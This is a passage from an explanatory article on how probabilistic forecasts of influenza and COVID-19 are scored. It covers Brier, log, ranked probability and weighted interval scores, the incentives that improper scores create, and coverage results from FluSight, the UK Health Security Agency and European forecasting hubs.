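| Higher | 1.042 | 0.667 | 1.715 | 1.099 | 0.751 | 0.556 |

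By every score, the experts would have done worse with a lower peak than with a similar one, and worst with a higher peak. If the peak had been lower, they would have done clearly worse than a forecast of equal thirds by the Brier and log scores, but very slightly better by the RPS. The RPS would have favored them because most of their misplaced probability was on "similar", which is next to "lower", and only 18% was on "higher", at the far end.

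Swapping two of the experts' probabilities shows the effect of category order. Suppose another forecaster had put 54% on "lower", 28% on "similar" and 18% on "higher", and the peak had turned out higher. Both forecasts would have the same Brier score (1.042) and the same log score (1.715). The RPS would be 0.964 for the second forecaster and 0.751 for the experts, whose most likely category was only one step from the outcome. A hospital that had planned for a similar winter would also have been better prepared than one that had planned for a quiet winter.

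*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that the Brier score treats categories as interchangeable labels, while the RPS, which Epstein introduced in 1969, treats them as ranked but assumes nothing about the distances between them. The Brier score is the natural choice when categories have no order, as with variants of a virus. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) uses it to score estimates of each variant's share of infections.

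The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, and it becomes infinite if that probability was zero. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, cite the view that scores of this kind suit statistical inference, while scores that account for how far the forecast was from the outcome suit many decisions. But they add that the log score's severity may be appropriate if a single badly wrong forecast would have very serious consequences.

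Scores from different sources are often on different scales. The variant study scales its Brier score to run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, and many authors divide the RPS by r − 1. Brier scores also depend on the number of categories. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) notes that, on the 0-to-2 scale, spreading probability equally over C categories gives a score of (C − 1)/C, which is 0.5 for two categories, 0.667 for three and 0.8 for five. A score of 0.6 is therefore worse than an equal spread when there are two categories, but better when there are three or five.

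### Why a score should be proper

Someone who had put 100% on "similar" would have scored 0 by all three measures, better than the experts. But if the experts' percentages were the true chances, that forecaster could expect a Brier score of 0.92, worse than the experts' 0.598, because the outcome would be something else 46% of the time and the forecast would then score 2. A forecast of equal thirds would score 0.667 whatever happened, and even perfectly calibrated experts would score worse than that in 46% of winters.

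All three scores are proper, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by misstating their beliefs. For the Brier score, stating p when the true chances are q adds the sum of (p − q)² over the categories to the expected score, as in the yes-or-no case. The same argument applies to each term of the RPS.

FluSight used an improper score for several seasons. It sorted the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness into bins 0.1 percentage points wide, and the season's timing into weeks. Under the 2015–16 rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team's score was the logarithm of the total probability it had given to the correct bin and the bins on either side. CDC used the logarithm without the minus sign, so higher was better and 0 was perfect. In CDC's example, a team gives week 44 a 20% chance of being the season's first week, week 45 30% and week 46 10%. If the season starts in week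 45, the team scores ln(0.6), or −0.51.

FluSight later widened the band for the weekly forecasts to five bins on either side, so that anything within 0.5 percentage points counted as accurate. One reason for this tolerance was that surveillance figures change after publication. Another was that a forecast one bin off may be just as useful to a health department. The score's defenders argued that it measured accuracy of practical significance.

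*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows that the tolerance band gives teams an incentive to submit forecasts narrower than their beliefs. Adding up the probability on three neighboring weeks is the same as averaging over them and multiplying by three, so the tolerance-band score is the ordinary log score of a blurred version of the forecast, plus a constant. Since the ordinary log score is proper, a team does best when the blurred version is as close as possible to what it believes, and it has to submit a narrower forecast to offset the blurring.

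Suppose a team thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. If it reports those probabilities, it scores ln(2/3) when the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and 0 when it comes in week 4, for an expected score of −0.27. If it falsely claims to be certain of week 4, it gets the best possible score, 0, whichever week the peak comes, because all three weeks are within one week of week 4.

The distortion can also lead a team to rule out the week it considers most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a team gives week 4 a one-in-three chance and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 a one-in-six chance each. If it submits these probabilities, its expected score is −0.64. It can raise that to −0.46, the highest possible, by submitting 50% for week 3 and 50% for week 5.

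Bracher then applied the strategy to national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest teams, had submitted for 2016–17. Rewriting each forecast to maximize its expected score improved the season's average for all seven targets. The average improved most for forecasts one week ahead, from −0.30 to −0.19, which means the geometric mean of the probability inside the tolerance band rose from 74% to 83%. The rewritten forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

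Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But teams commonly tune their models on past seasons to do well on the official score, which could make their forecasts too narrow without anyone intending it. Some of the overconfidence in FluSight forecasts from those years may therefore come from the scoring rule, which matters when using those forecasts to study stated confidence.

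FluSight used the tolerance band until its 2018–19 edition, according to Bracher and colleagues, then switched to the ordinary log score with a floor of −10. They note that the floor makes this score improper too. A team that believes an outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance would expect to score better by stating zero, because the penalty stops at −10, though in practice the incentive is tiny.

When FluSight switched to hospital admissions, it stopped asking for binned probabilities for its main target. Teams instead submitted 23 quantiles (values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability), as *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes. CDC scores these with the weighted interval score (WIS), which gives credit for near misses because it measures how far the outcome was from the forecast. WIS is also proper, so teams cannot expect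 to improve their scores by submitting narrower intervals than they believe.

### FluSight's rate-trend categories

FluSight still collects optional category forecasts. Teams divide probability among "large decrease", "decrease", "stable", "increase" and "large increase" in influenza hospital admissions. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* defines the change as the admission rate per 100,000 people in the target week minus the rate in the week before the forecast week. CDC derived the thresholds between categories from past surveillance data, and they differ by horizon but not by state. CDC evaluates the forecasts against the final data at the end of the season.

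Any difference of fewer than 10 admissions counts as "stable". Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* that real changes are hard to tell from noise when counts are low. The rule makes "stable" more common in small states. In a state of 600,000 people, a rise of nine admissions is 1.5 per 100,000 and is always "stable". In a state of 30 million, a rise of 1.5 per 100,000 is 450 admissions, and its category depends on the thresholds. A forecaster who knows only each state's population can therefore beat a baseline that gives each of the five categories equal probability. A fairer baseline would use each state's own past category frequencies.

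Those frequencies vary between seasons. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* set thresholds using one surveillance system and applied them to two seasons of data from another. The number of stable weeks was consistent, but there were more large increases and decreases in 2022–23 than in 2023–24. FluSight also changed its thresholds for 2024–25, according to the release notes of a forecasting package on R-universe, so the same change may be classified differently from one season to the next.

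Published scores for these forecasts are scarce. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* compares 28 models by WIS and by how often their intervals contained the outcome, but gives no results for the categories. Such results would also have left out the season's best model by WIS, because its team made no category forecasts, as *Flusion* (2024) reports. CDC's public forecasts describe direction in words. *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 2, 2025* (2025), for example, predicted that weekly admissions would "likely decrease nationally", with 1,100 to 11,900 expected in the week ending April 19. It gave no probability for "decrease", so none of the three scores can be calculated for that statement.

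Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, evaluated the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts of a similar target, the trend in hospital admissions for COVID-19 and influenza. The agency classed a change of at least 20% over 14 days as an increase or decrease, and anything smaller as "stable". The probability of each category was the share of simulations that fell in it, so if 350 of 500 simulations showed an increase, the forecast was a 70% chance of an increase.

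At the national level, the agency's combined forecasts had a mean RPS of 0.163 for COVID-19 and 0.161 for influenza. The individual models in them averaged 0.188 and 0.271, so combining models clearly helped for influenza. A later passage in the paper gives 0.188 and 0.271 for the combined forecasts themselves, apparently by mistake.

The agency's average RPS of 0.163 is harder to interpret. Kennedy and colleagues divide the RPS by two, so a forecast that gives each of the three categories a probability of one third scores 0.111 when the trend is stable and 0.278 when it is not. This equal-thirds forecast would average 0.163 if about 69% of the outcomes were stable. Kennedy and colleagues describe that winter's COVID-19 epidemic as nearly flat, so the equal-thirds forecast might have scored close to the agency's.

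Forecasts that do better on the numbers can also do worse on the direction. Kennedy and colleagues compared the agency's influenza forecasts with all possible combinations of three models, rerun after the season. Nationally, the agency's forecasts were 47% better than these combinations by an interval score for admissions, but 22% worse by the RPS for direction. The reruns had the advantage of revised data for both scores.

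### What plain accuracy hides

The simplest measure is how often the category forecast as most likely occurred. For England as a whole, this was 56% of the time for COVID-19 and 63% for influenza. For the seven health service regions, it was 33% for COVID-19, which Kennedy and colleagues describe as at least as good as random chance. But with three categories, the most common one must occur at least a third of the time, so someone who named it every week would have done at least as well, though they would have had to know in advance which one it was. Kennedy and colleagues note that this measure is not a proper score.

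Plain accuracy also ignores stated confidence. Suppose that over 200 weeks, cases are stable in 140, increase in 30 and decrease in 30. One forecaster says "stable" every week with 100% confidence. A second gives the long-run frequencies every week, 70% for "stable" and 15% for each of the other categories. A third can tell quiet weeks from unsettled ones. This forecaster gives "stable" 90% and the others 5% each in the 100 quiet weeks, then gives "stable" 50% and the others 25% each in the 100 unsettled weeks. The third forecaster's probabilities match how often each outcome occurs in both kinds of week.

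| Forecaster | Likeliest category correct | Brier score | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stable", 100% | 70% | 0.600 | infinite | 0.300 |
| Long-run frequencies | 70% | 0.465 | 0.819 | 0.255 |
| Separates quiet from unsettled weeks | 70% | 0.405 | 0.717 | 0.235 |

All three forecasters have the same accuracy because "stable" is the most likely category in every forecast. Their proper scores differ because these scores penalize the first forecaster for the 60 changes it had ruled out and reward the third for identifying when a change was more likely. This would be useful to a health department, since a 50% chance of a change calls for more preparation than a 10% chance.

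The first forecaster gets the most important weeks wrong, and those weeks are hard for real models to forecast too. The FluSight ensemble's 50% interval missed the rise in national admissions in November 2023 and the fall in January 2024. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy again declined during rapid changes in 2025–26. Reporting scores separately for weeks of increase, stability and decrease would show how much of a good average comes from stable weeks. This split is useful only for diagnosis, because forecasters ranked on the weeks of increase alone could improve their rank by always predicting an increase.

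### Making a confidence tier count

None of the formulas above uses CDC's "low confidence" label, so if CDC had written "high confidence", the Brier score would still be 0.322, the log score 0.616 and the RPS 0.111. A proper score encourages forecasters to report their probabilities honestly, but not to choose the confidence tier carefully. They may even have a reason to choose "low" every time, since it gives them an excuse if the forecast fails and brings no penalty if it succeeds.

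Multiplying the result by the confidence tier would not solve the problem, because everyone would declare high confidence. Suppose a forecaster's lead over equal thirds counted once with low confidence and three times with high confidence. A forecaster who honestly reports probabilities p expects a Brier score lead equal to the sum of (p − 1/3)², which is 0.069 for CDC's experts. This sum is never negative, so forecasters would always want to triple it.

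For a tier to be informative, the penalty for being wrong has to grow faster than the reward for being right. The following points would achieve this for statements that are either right or wrong:

| Tier | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Moderate | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

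A forecaster who thinks a statement has a 75% chance of being right expects 0.75 points from "low", 1 from "moderate" and 0.75 from "high", so "moderate" is the best choice. The points give each tier a range of probabilities, which CDC's own labels lack. An agency could achieve much the same by publishing a probability for each tier, such as 60%, 75% and 90%, and scoring the chosen tier's probability with (p − y)². The tier whose probability is closest to the forecaster's belief would then have the best expected score.

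Either scheme would suit CDC's projections for the three separate diseases, which had a tier but no probability. Someone would have to fix the statements in advance, since a forecaster could otherwise collect points by making very broad ones. Neither scheme suits "roughly 80%, with low confidence", because the tier would only repeat the probability in a coarser form. Under the points above, for example, an 82% chance calls for "high".

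If "low confidence" instead means that the 80% could easily change, the score has to measure that change. The agency could forecast how much its probability will change by the next update: less than 5 percentage points, 5 to 15, or more than 15. "High confidence" might stand for probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% in those categories, and "low confidence" for 30%, 40% and 30%. Because the categories are ordered, the RPS can score the label once the update appears.

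The weakness of this approach is that the agency controls its own updates, so it could make "high confidence" look justified by not revising the probability. Scoring every update against the final outcome with a proper score would discourage this, because an agency that ignored new evidence to protect its label would expect a worse score for the unrevised probability.

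## Scoring forecasts given as intervals

Forecasts of a number, such as next week's hospital admissions, usually come with intervals. The simplest check on these is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Coverage above the stated level means the intervals were too wide and the forecaster was underconfident, while coverage below it means overconfidence.

Coverage measures only how often the intervals contain the outcome, so it is easy to game. A forecaster could get perfect coverage for 80% intervals, with forecasts useless to a hospital, by giving a range from zero to the entire population four times out of five and an impossible range the fifth time.

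Real forecasts of very different quality can also have the same coverage. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of weighting the models in FluSight's ensemble. For national influenza admissions in 2022–23, the 95% intervals of two of these ensembles had the same coverage, 78.8%. One ensemble missed by an average of 3,579 admissions and had a weighted interval score of 2,502 (lower is better), while the other missed by an average of 5,340 and scored 9,145.

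### The interval score

The interval score takes account of both the width of an interval and the size of any miss. Suppose an interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Then

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer limit, if y is outside).

Lower scores are better. If the outcome falls outside an 80% interval, the score rises by 10 for each admission between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. For a 95% interval it rises by 40, because the forecaster claimed to be more certain.

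Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 140 to 180 admissions and another gives 100 to 260. If 170 patients are admitted, both intervals contain the outcome and the scores are just the widths, 40 and 160. If 200 patients are admitted, the narrow interval misses by 20, which adds a penalty of 200 and brings its score to 240, while the wide interval still scores 160. Lower scores are better, so the narrow interval scores better if it misses by fewer than 12 admissions, which covers any outcome from 129 to 191.

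The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper limit by one admission adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above the limit, so it improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than α/2. For an 80% interval, the best upper limit is therefore the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

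### From one interval to a whole forecast

Most forecasting projects ask for a median and several intervals. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines them. For a median m and K intervals, Bracher and colleagues define it as

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½).

Suppose the narrow forecast above also has a median of 160 and a 50% interval of 150 to 170, while the wide forecast has a median of 180 and a 50% interval of 140 to 220. If 200 patients are admitted, the narrow forecast's median is off by 40. Its 50% interval scores 20 + 4 × 30 = 140, and its 80% interval scores 240. Its WIS is therefore (20 + 35 + 24)/2.5, or 31.6.

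WIS splits into three parts: the width of the intervals, a penalty for overprediction (when the outcome is lower than forecast) and a penalty for underprediction (when it is higher). In the table, the penalties include the median's error.

| Forecast | Admissions | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 170 | 3.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Narrow | 200 | 3.6 | 0 | 28.0 | 31.6 |
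| Wide | 170 | 14.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Wide | 200 | 14.4 | 0 | 4.0 | 18.4 |

Over many forecasts, a large width component in the score suggests underconfidence, while large penalties suggest that the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. If nearly all the penalty is for underprediction, the forecasts were too low, and widening the intervals would reduce the penalty without correcting that bias.

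WIS approximates an older measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which needs the full probability distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or lower, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed outcome y is x or lower and 0 otherwise. At each value of x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for forecasting whether the outcome will be x or lower. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold, just as the ranked probability score does over a few categories. For whole-number outcomes, CRPS and the ranked probability score are the same.

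With many evenly spaced intervals, WIS is very close to CRPS. Influenza and COVID-19 forecasts in the United States use the median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. Bracher and colleagues scored 26 FluSight models from 2016–17 with both WIS and CRPS, and the results agreed almost perfectly.

If a forecast is a single number, both scores equal the absolute error, so they have the same units as the data. A WIS of 18.4 admissions can be compared directly with a point forecast's error of 18.4 admissions.

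### How a good WIS can hide poor coverage

Suppose 170 and 200 admissions are equally likely. The narrow 80% interval, 140 to 180, will contain the outcome only half the time, while the wide one always will. But the narrow interval's average score is 140, better than the wide interval's 160. (On the full WIS, the wide forecast scores slightly better, 17.4 to 18.6, because its median is closer to the outcomes on average.) A forecaster who knew the true chances would give 170 to 200 and score 30 every time. Under a proper score, this forecast has the best expected score, but of two flawed forecasts, the one with better coverage can still score worse.

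WIS also penalizes near misses only lightly. The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so the penalty for missing an interval is only the distance of the miss divided by K + ½. With 11 intervals, an outcome one admission above a 95% interval incurs a penalty of less than 0.1 for that interval, whereas coverage counts it as a complete miss.

In FluSight's 2022–23 season, the model with the best WIS, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had 95% intervals that contained only 78% of outcomes. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, its relative WIS was 0.61, meaning its score was 39% lower than the baseline forecast's. A University of Massachusetts model's 95% intervals contained 89% of outcomes, but its relative WIS was worse, at 0.80.

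*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives a similar comparison over two influenza seasons. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had a relative WIS of 0.709, but its 95% intervals contained only 69.9% of the observed values. Two ensembles that averaged the models' probability distributions reached 96.0% coverage with a slightly worse relative WIS of 0.730, so someone choosing by WIS alone would pick MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH despite its low coverage.

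Coverage can also be poor because intervals are too wide. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead influenza forecasts for 2016–17. One model's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and the other's contained all of them. The second model's coverage was further from 80%, but its WIS was better, at 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The two models' intervals were about equally wide, so the second model's better score came from where its intervals were positioned.

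The log score penalizes forecasts much more heavily than the WIS does when they give too little probability to extreme outcomes. Two other models from that season did this, and they had exceptionally poor log scores but fairly good WIS because their central estimates were accurate. A log score can't be calculated from intervals alone, so a WIS table also needs a coverage column.

### Cooke's objection

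In *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Cooke (2022) argues that scores for individual forecasts are generally unfit for evaluating forecasters. Suppose someone gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. Their total score will be the same whether the tosses land 100 heads or 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would show that the probabilities were badly wrong.

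Cooke is right that the Brier score is 0.25 in both cases, but Murphy's decomposition of the score distinguishes them. With 50 heads, the whole score comes from uncertainty and the reliability term is zero, whereas with 100 heads it all comes from miscalibration. Comparing forecasters would also reveal the miscalibration, since a rival who gave heads a 90% probability each time would have scored 0.01 when all 100 tosses were heads. The example is a good reason not to test calibration with an average score, but the score can still rank forecasters who predicted the same events.

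Cooke also complains that the interval score rewards narrowness too much. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A correct 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. A forecaster who gives the single point 0.5 and claims it has a 40% chance of containing the outcome gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.833, even though the true chance is zero.

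The trick works only if forecasters can choose their own level. Cooke notes that if everyone must give a 90% interval, the single point scores 5. The trick also fails at the 40% level, where an honest interval from 0.3 to 0.7 still scores better, with an expected score of 0.70. FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project that collected forecasts from dozens of US teams, both fix the levels in advance. But the objection does apply when comparing forecasters who used different levels, such as one agency's 50% intervals and another's 90% intervals.

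Cooke's alternative, known as the classical model, treats each forecaster as a statistical hypothesis. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, applied it to forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths. Cooke was one of the authors. They used five quantiles from each forecast (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%), which divide the possible outcomes into six ranges. If the forecasts are calibrated, these ranges should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of outcomes. The method then has two parts:

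- The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the forecaster's quantiles were right. Let s be the share of outcomes in a range, p the share expected, and J the number of outcomes. The test statistic is 2J times the sum of s × ln(s/p), which one compares with a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. A score below 0.05 counts as a rejection.
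- The information score is higher when a forecast concentrates its probability in a narrower range.

The overall score is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of about three, so a narrow forecast can hardly make up for poor calibration. The weighted interval score (WIS) lacks this safeguard against narrow, poorly calibrated forecasts.

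Colonna and colleagues evaluated four-week-ahead forecasts from 22 models on the same 1,572 outcomes from 49 states in 2021. Sixteen of the models failed on calibration, judged by their median score across states. The five least informative models were all among the six that passed. Only one of the four models with the best point forecasts was among the seven with the best overall scores, so accurate point forecasts were a poor guide to trustworthy intervals.

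A simple baseline forecast, which carried the latest week's deaths forward, had the third-best overall score. In an earlier evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts using WIS, the Forecast Hub's own team had found that most models beat the baseline. Colonna and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the scores used and partly to how each study combined results across weeks and places.

The Hub's ensemble, which CDC used, failed in 12 of the 49 states. Chance alone would produce about two or three failures. An ensemble weighted by Cooke's method failed in none, but its weights came from the same outcomes used to judge it.

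The result of the classical model's calibration test depends heavily on the number of outcomes, which was about 32 per state. Suppose a forecasting model's 90% intervals contained 24 of 32 outcomes, with four outcomes in each tail and six in each of the other ranges. Its calibration score would be about 0.29, a comfortable pass despite coverage of only 75%. With 64 outcomes in the same proportions, the score would drop to about 0.03 and the model would fail. The test also assumes that outcomes are independent, but successive weeks of an epidemic are not.

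### Large places and peak weeks

Because WIS is measured in admissions, cases or deaths, places and weeks with high counts dominate its average. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in two-week-ahead case forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. When the median forecast was ten times as large, WIS was typically about 7.5 times as large.

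Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting two when four occur. That makes sense for someone allocating beds nationally, but it suits other users less well, because a model could miss the start of every wave, when numbers are still low, and be penalized very little.

Bosse and colleagues propose taking the natural logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. A point forecast that is wrong by a factor of two then receives a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, whether the numbers are 200 and 400 or two and four.

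The log scale also measures errors in the forecast growth rate. Suppose a hospital has 100 admissions this week and 200 two weeks later. One forecaster predicted no change and another predicted 400. Admissions doubled once, but the first forecaster expected no doublings and the second expected two, so their errors in the growth rate were equal and opposite. Both score 0.69 on the log scale. On the ordinary scale, the first is off by 100 and the second by 200.

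In the European data, missing a downturn after a peak worsened models' scores a lot on the ordinary scale, while missing an upswing mattered more on the log scale. For any single forecast, the models usually ranked in much the same order on both scales. The rankings changed considerably when Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over many weeks and countries, although the Hub's ensemble still ranked first.

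The choice of scale can determine whether a model appears worth using. In FluSight's 2022–23 season, a model from Johns Hopkins University had a relative WIS of 1.88 on the ordinary scale, far worse than the baseline, but 0.82 on the log scale, clearly better than the baseline. Its coverage was the same on both scales, because taking logarithms of the outcome and the interval's limits doesn't change whether the outcome falls inside the interval.

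Zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. When Bosse and colleagues added only 0.001, the smallest countries received the most weight. The score stays proper if forecasts and outcomes are converted to logarithms before scoring. Taking the logarithm of a finished WIS makes it improper, and in a simulation this favored overconfident models.

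For its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC scored FluSight forecasts on the log scale and left out the national forecasts because their numbers were so much larger than the states'. The UK Health Security Agency instead divides admissions by population, as Kennedy and colleagues describe, so that regions of different sizes are comparable. Peak weeks still count for more than quiet ones, which the agency considers useful for hospital managers with limited beds.

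### Scoring several places together, and scoring decisions

Averaging WIS over regions treats each region's forecast separately. A hospital network that shares staff between two regions also needs to know whether both are likely to be busy at once. The energy score tests this. It extends CRPS to several quantities:

Energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here y is the list of outcomes, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, E is the average over such draws, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. For a single quantity, the formula gives the CRPS.

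Suppose two forecasters each give two regions a 50% chance of 0 extra patients and a 50% chance of 100. The first says both regions will have the same number, so the total will be 0 or 200. The second says exactly one region will have 100, so the total is certain to be 100. If both regions have 100, the two forecasters have the same CRPS in each region, 25, because their forecasts for any one region are identical. The energy score is 35.4 for the first forecaster and 64.6 for the second.

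Calculating it requires simulations that cover all the regions or weeks jointly. For hospital admissions, FluSight collects a set of quantiles for each region and week, which does not show whether high values in one region or week tend to occur with high values in another.

Another approach is to score the decision a forecast would lead to. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) consider an official dividing a fixed supply of a resource, such as ventilators, among several places. The official chooses the division that minimizes the unmet need expected under the forecast. The allocation score is the part of the resulting unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided.

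In one of their examples, the forecast need averages 1 unit in one place and 4 in another, with the same shape of distribution in both. An official with 10 units would send 2 to the first place and 8 to the second. If the actual needs are 1 and 10, the second place is 2 units short. With perfect foresight, the official would have sent it 9 units and left it 1 short. The allocation score is the difference between these shortfalls, which is 1. With only 5 units to share, the official would send 1 and 4, leaving 6 units of need unmet. No other split would leave less, so the score would be 0.

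A forecast that two places will need 2 and 8 units would lead to the same division of supplies as a forecast of 1 and 4, and get the same score, although it predicts twice as much need. The allocation score therefore mainly tests whether forecasters know which places will need more than others. It can't replace coverage, since forecasts that are too high everywhere can still lead to a good division. It also assumes that the supplies do not change the need, so it can't be used for vaccines.

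Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions around the Omicron peak of January 2022. Its ranking of the models could differ substantially from their ranking by WIS. The choice of score therefore matters, but the study did not reconstruct any real allocation, so it does not show how much any forecast helped.

### Coverage in COVID-19 case forecasts

The largest test of coverage is *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, by Lopez, Cramer and colleagues. It evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. About 9.4 million of these were for individual counties. All the forecasts cover the same few national waves, so they provide much less independent evidence than 9.7 million unrelated forecasts would.

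Most teams were overconfident. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels. It stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its results exclude some of the hardest weeks. Some other models' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36%.

Coverage of 95% intervals was worst when cases were rising, falling below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The ensemble often predicted that cases would probably or possibly rise, but failed to predict how fast. After repeated failures, CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the actual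 number of cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

Lopez and colleagues also compared WIS across phases, which they defined using estimates of how many people each infected person was infecting. Relative to the baseline, most models did better at peaks and low points than during rises and declines. The baseline always predicts no change, so it should do badly when cases are changing quickly, but it still beat many teams in those phases, solely because its intervals were wide.

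### Coverage in influenza forecasts

FluSight's intervals for hospital admissions have been closer to their stated levels. In 2021–22, coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals declined from 89% one week ahead to 83% four weeks ahead. In 2022–23, it declined from 86% to 78%. Frutos and colleagues calculated the ensemble's coverage for three seasons, combining all horizons:

| Season | National, 50% intervals | National, 95% intervals | States, 50% intervals | States, 95% intervals |
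|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

The 95% intervals improved after 2022–23, when influenza rose unusually early and fast. An easier season could explain the better result in 2023–24, but it is a less plausible explanation for 2024–25, which had several peaks and rapid changes.

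In 2024–25, the ensemble's 50% intervals were too wide, making it underconfident about ordinary weeks, while its 95% intervals were still slightly too narrow, making it overconfident about extreme ones. Widening or narrowing every interval by the same proportion would fix one problem and make the other worse.

Season averages also hide the weeks when forecasts fail. In the worst week of 2022–23, during the rapid rise in November, the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of places. Coverage of its four-week-ahead intervals fell as low as 15% in one week. In 2023–24, coverage was lowest in the week ending December 30, when national admissions peaked. The ensemble was one of only nine models with coverage above 90% that season.

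### Recent results for COVID-19, RSV and Europe

COVID-19 forecasts in the United States have improved since the pandemic waves. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that coverage of 50% intervals was mostly within 10 percentage points of 50%, closer than for influenza. More teams had coverage below 50% than above it, so some overconfidence remained.

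Kennedy and colleagues found that the UK Health Security Agency's 90% intervals for COVID-19 and influenza admissions in England had close to 90% coverage in winter 2024–25. The 50% intervals were often too wide, as FluSight's were that season. Coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. Their main analysis excluded the agency's forecasts of RSV admissions, which came from an ensemble of only three models.

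English forecasts were less reliable earlier in the pandemic. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* evaluated forecasts for individual hospital trusts, where an ensemble's 90% intervals contained 76% of outcomes two weeks ahead. The two results are not directly comparable, because single trusts are harder to forecast than whole regions and COVID-19 levels barely changed in the winter of 2024–25.

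Elsewhere in Europe, forecasters still tend to be somewhat overconfident. RespiCast, a forecasting hub that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, combines forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection for 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) evaluates its ensemble over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat the baseline on WIS in most countries. Its intervals were broadly reliable but generally too narrow, especially in some countries.

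## Do narrower forecasts have smaller errors?

A forecaster whose 50% intervals contain half of all outcomes may still be unable to tell which forecasts will have large errors. Narrow intervals deserve more trust than wide ones if their forecasts have smaller errors on average, which is a form of discrimination. The intervals should also be calibrated at every width, meaning that narrow and wide intervals both contain the outcome at the stated rate.

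Suppose two forecasters predict weekly hospital admissions. Each gives a 50% interval that extends 7 admissions on either side of the central estimate in half of their forecasts, and 27 in the other half. Both forecasters' errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The spread of the first forecaster's errors matches the width of the interval, while the spread of the second's is the same for both widths.

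| Forecaster | 50% interval | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ±7 | 8 | 50% |
| First | ±27 | 32 | 50% |
| Second | ±7 | 18 | 24% |
| Second | ±27 | 18 | 76% |

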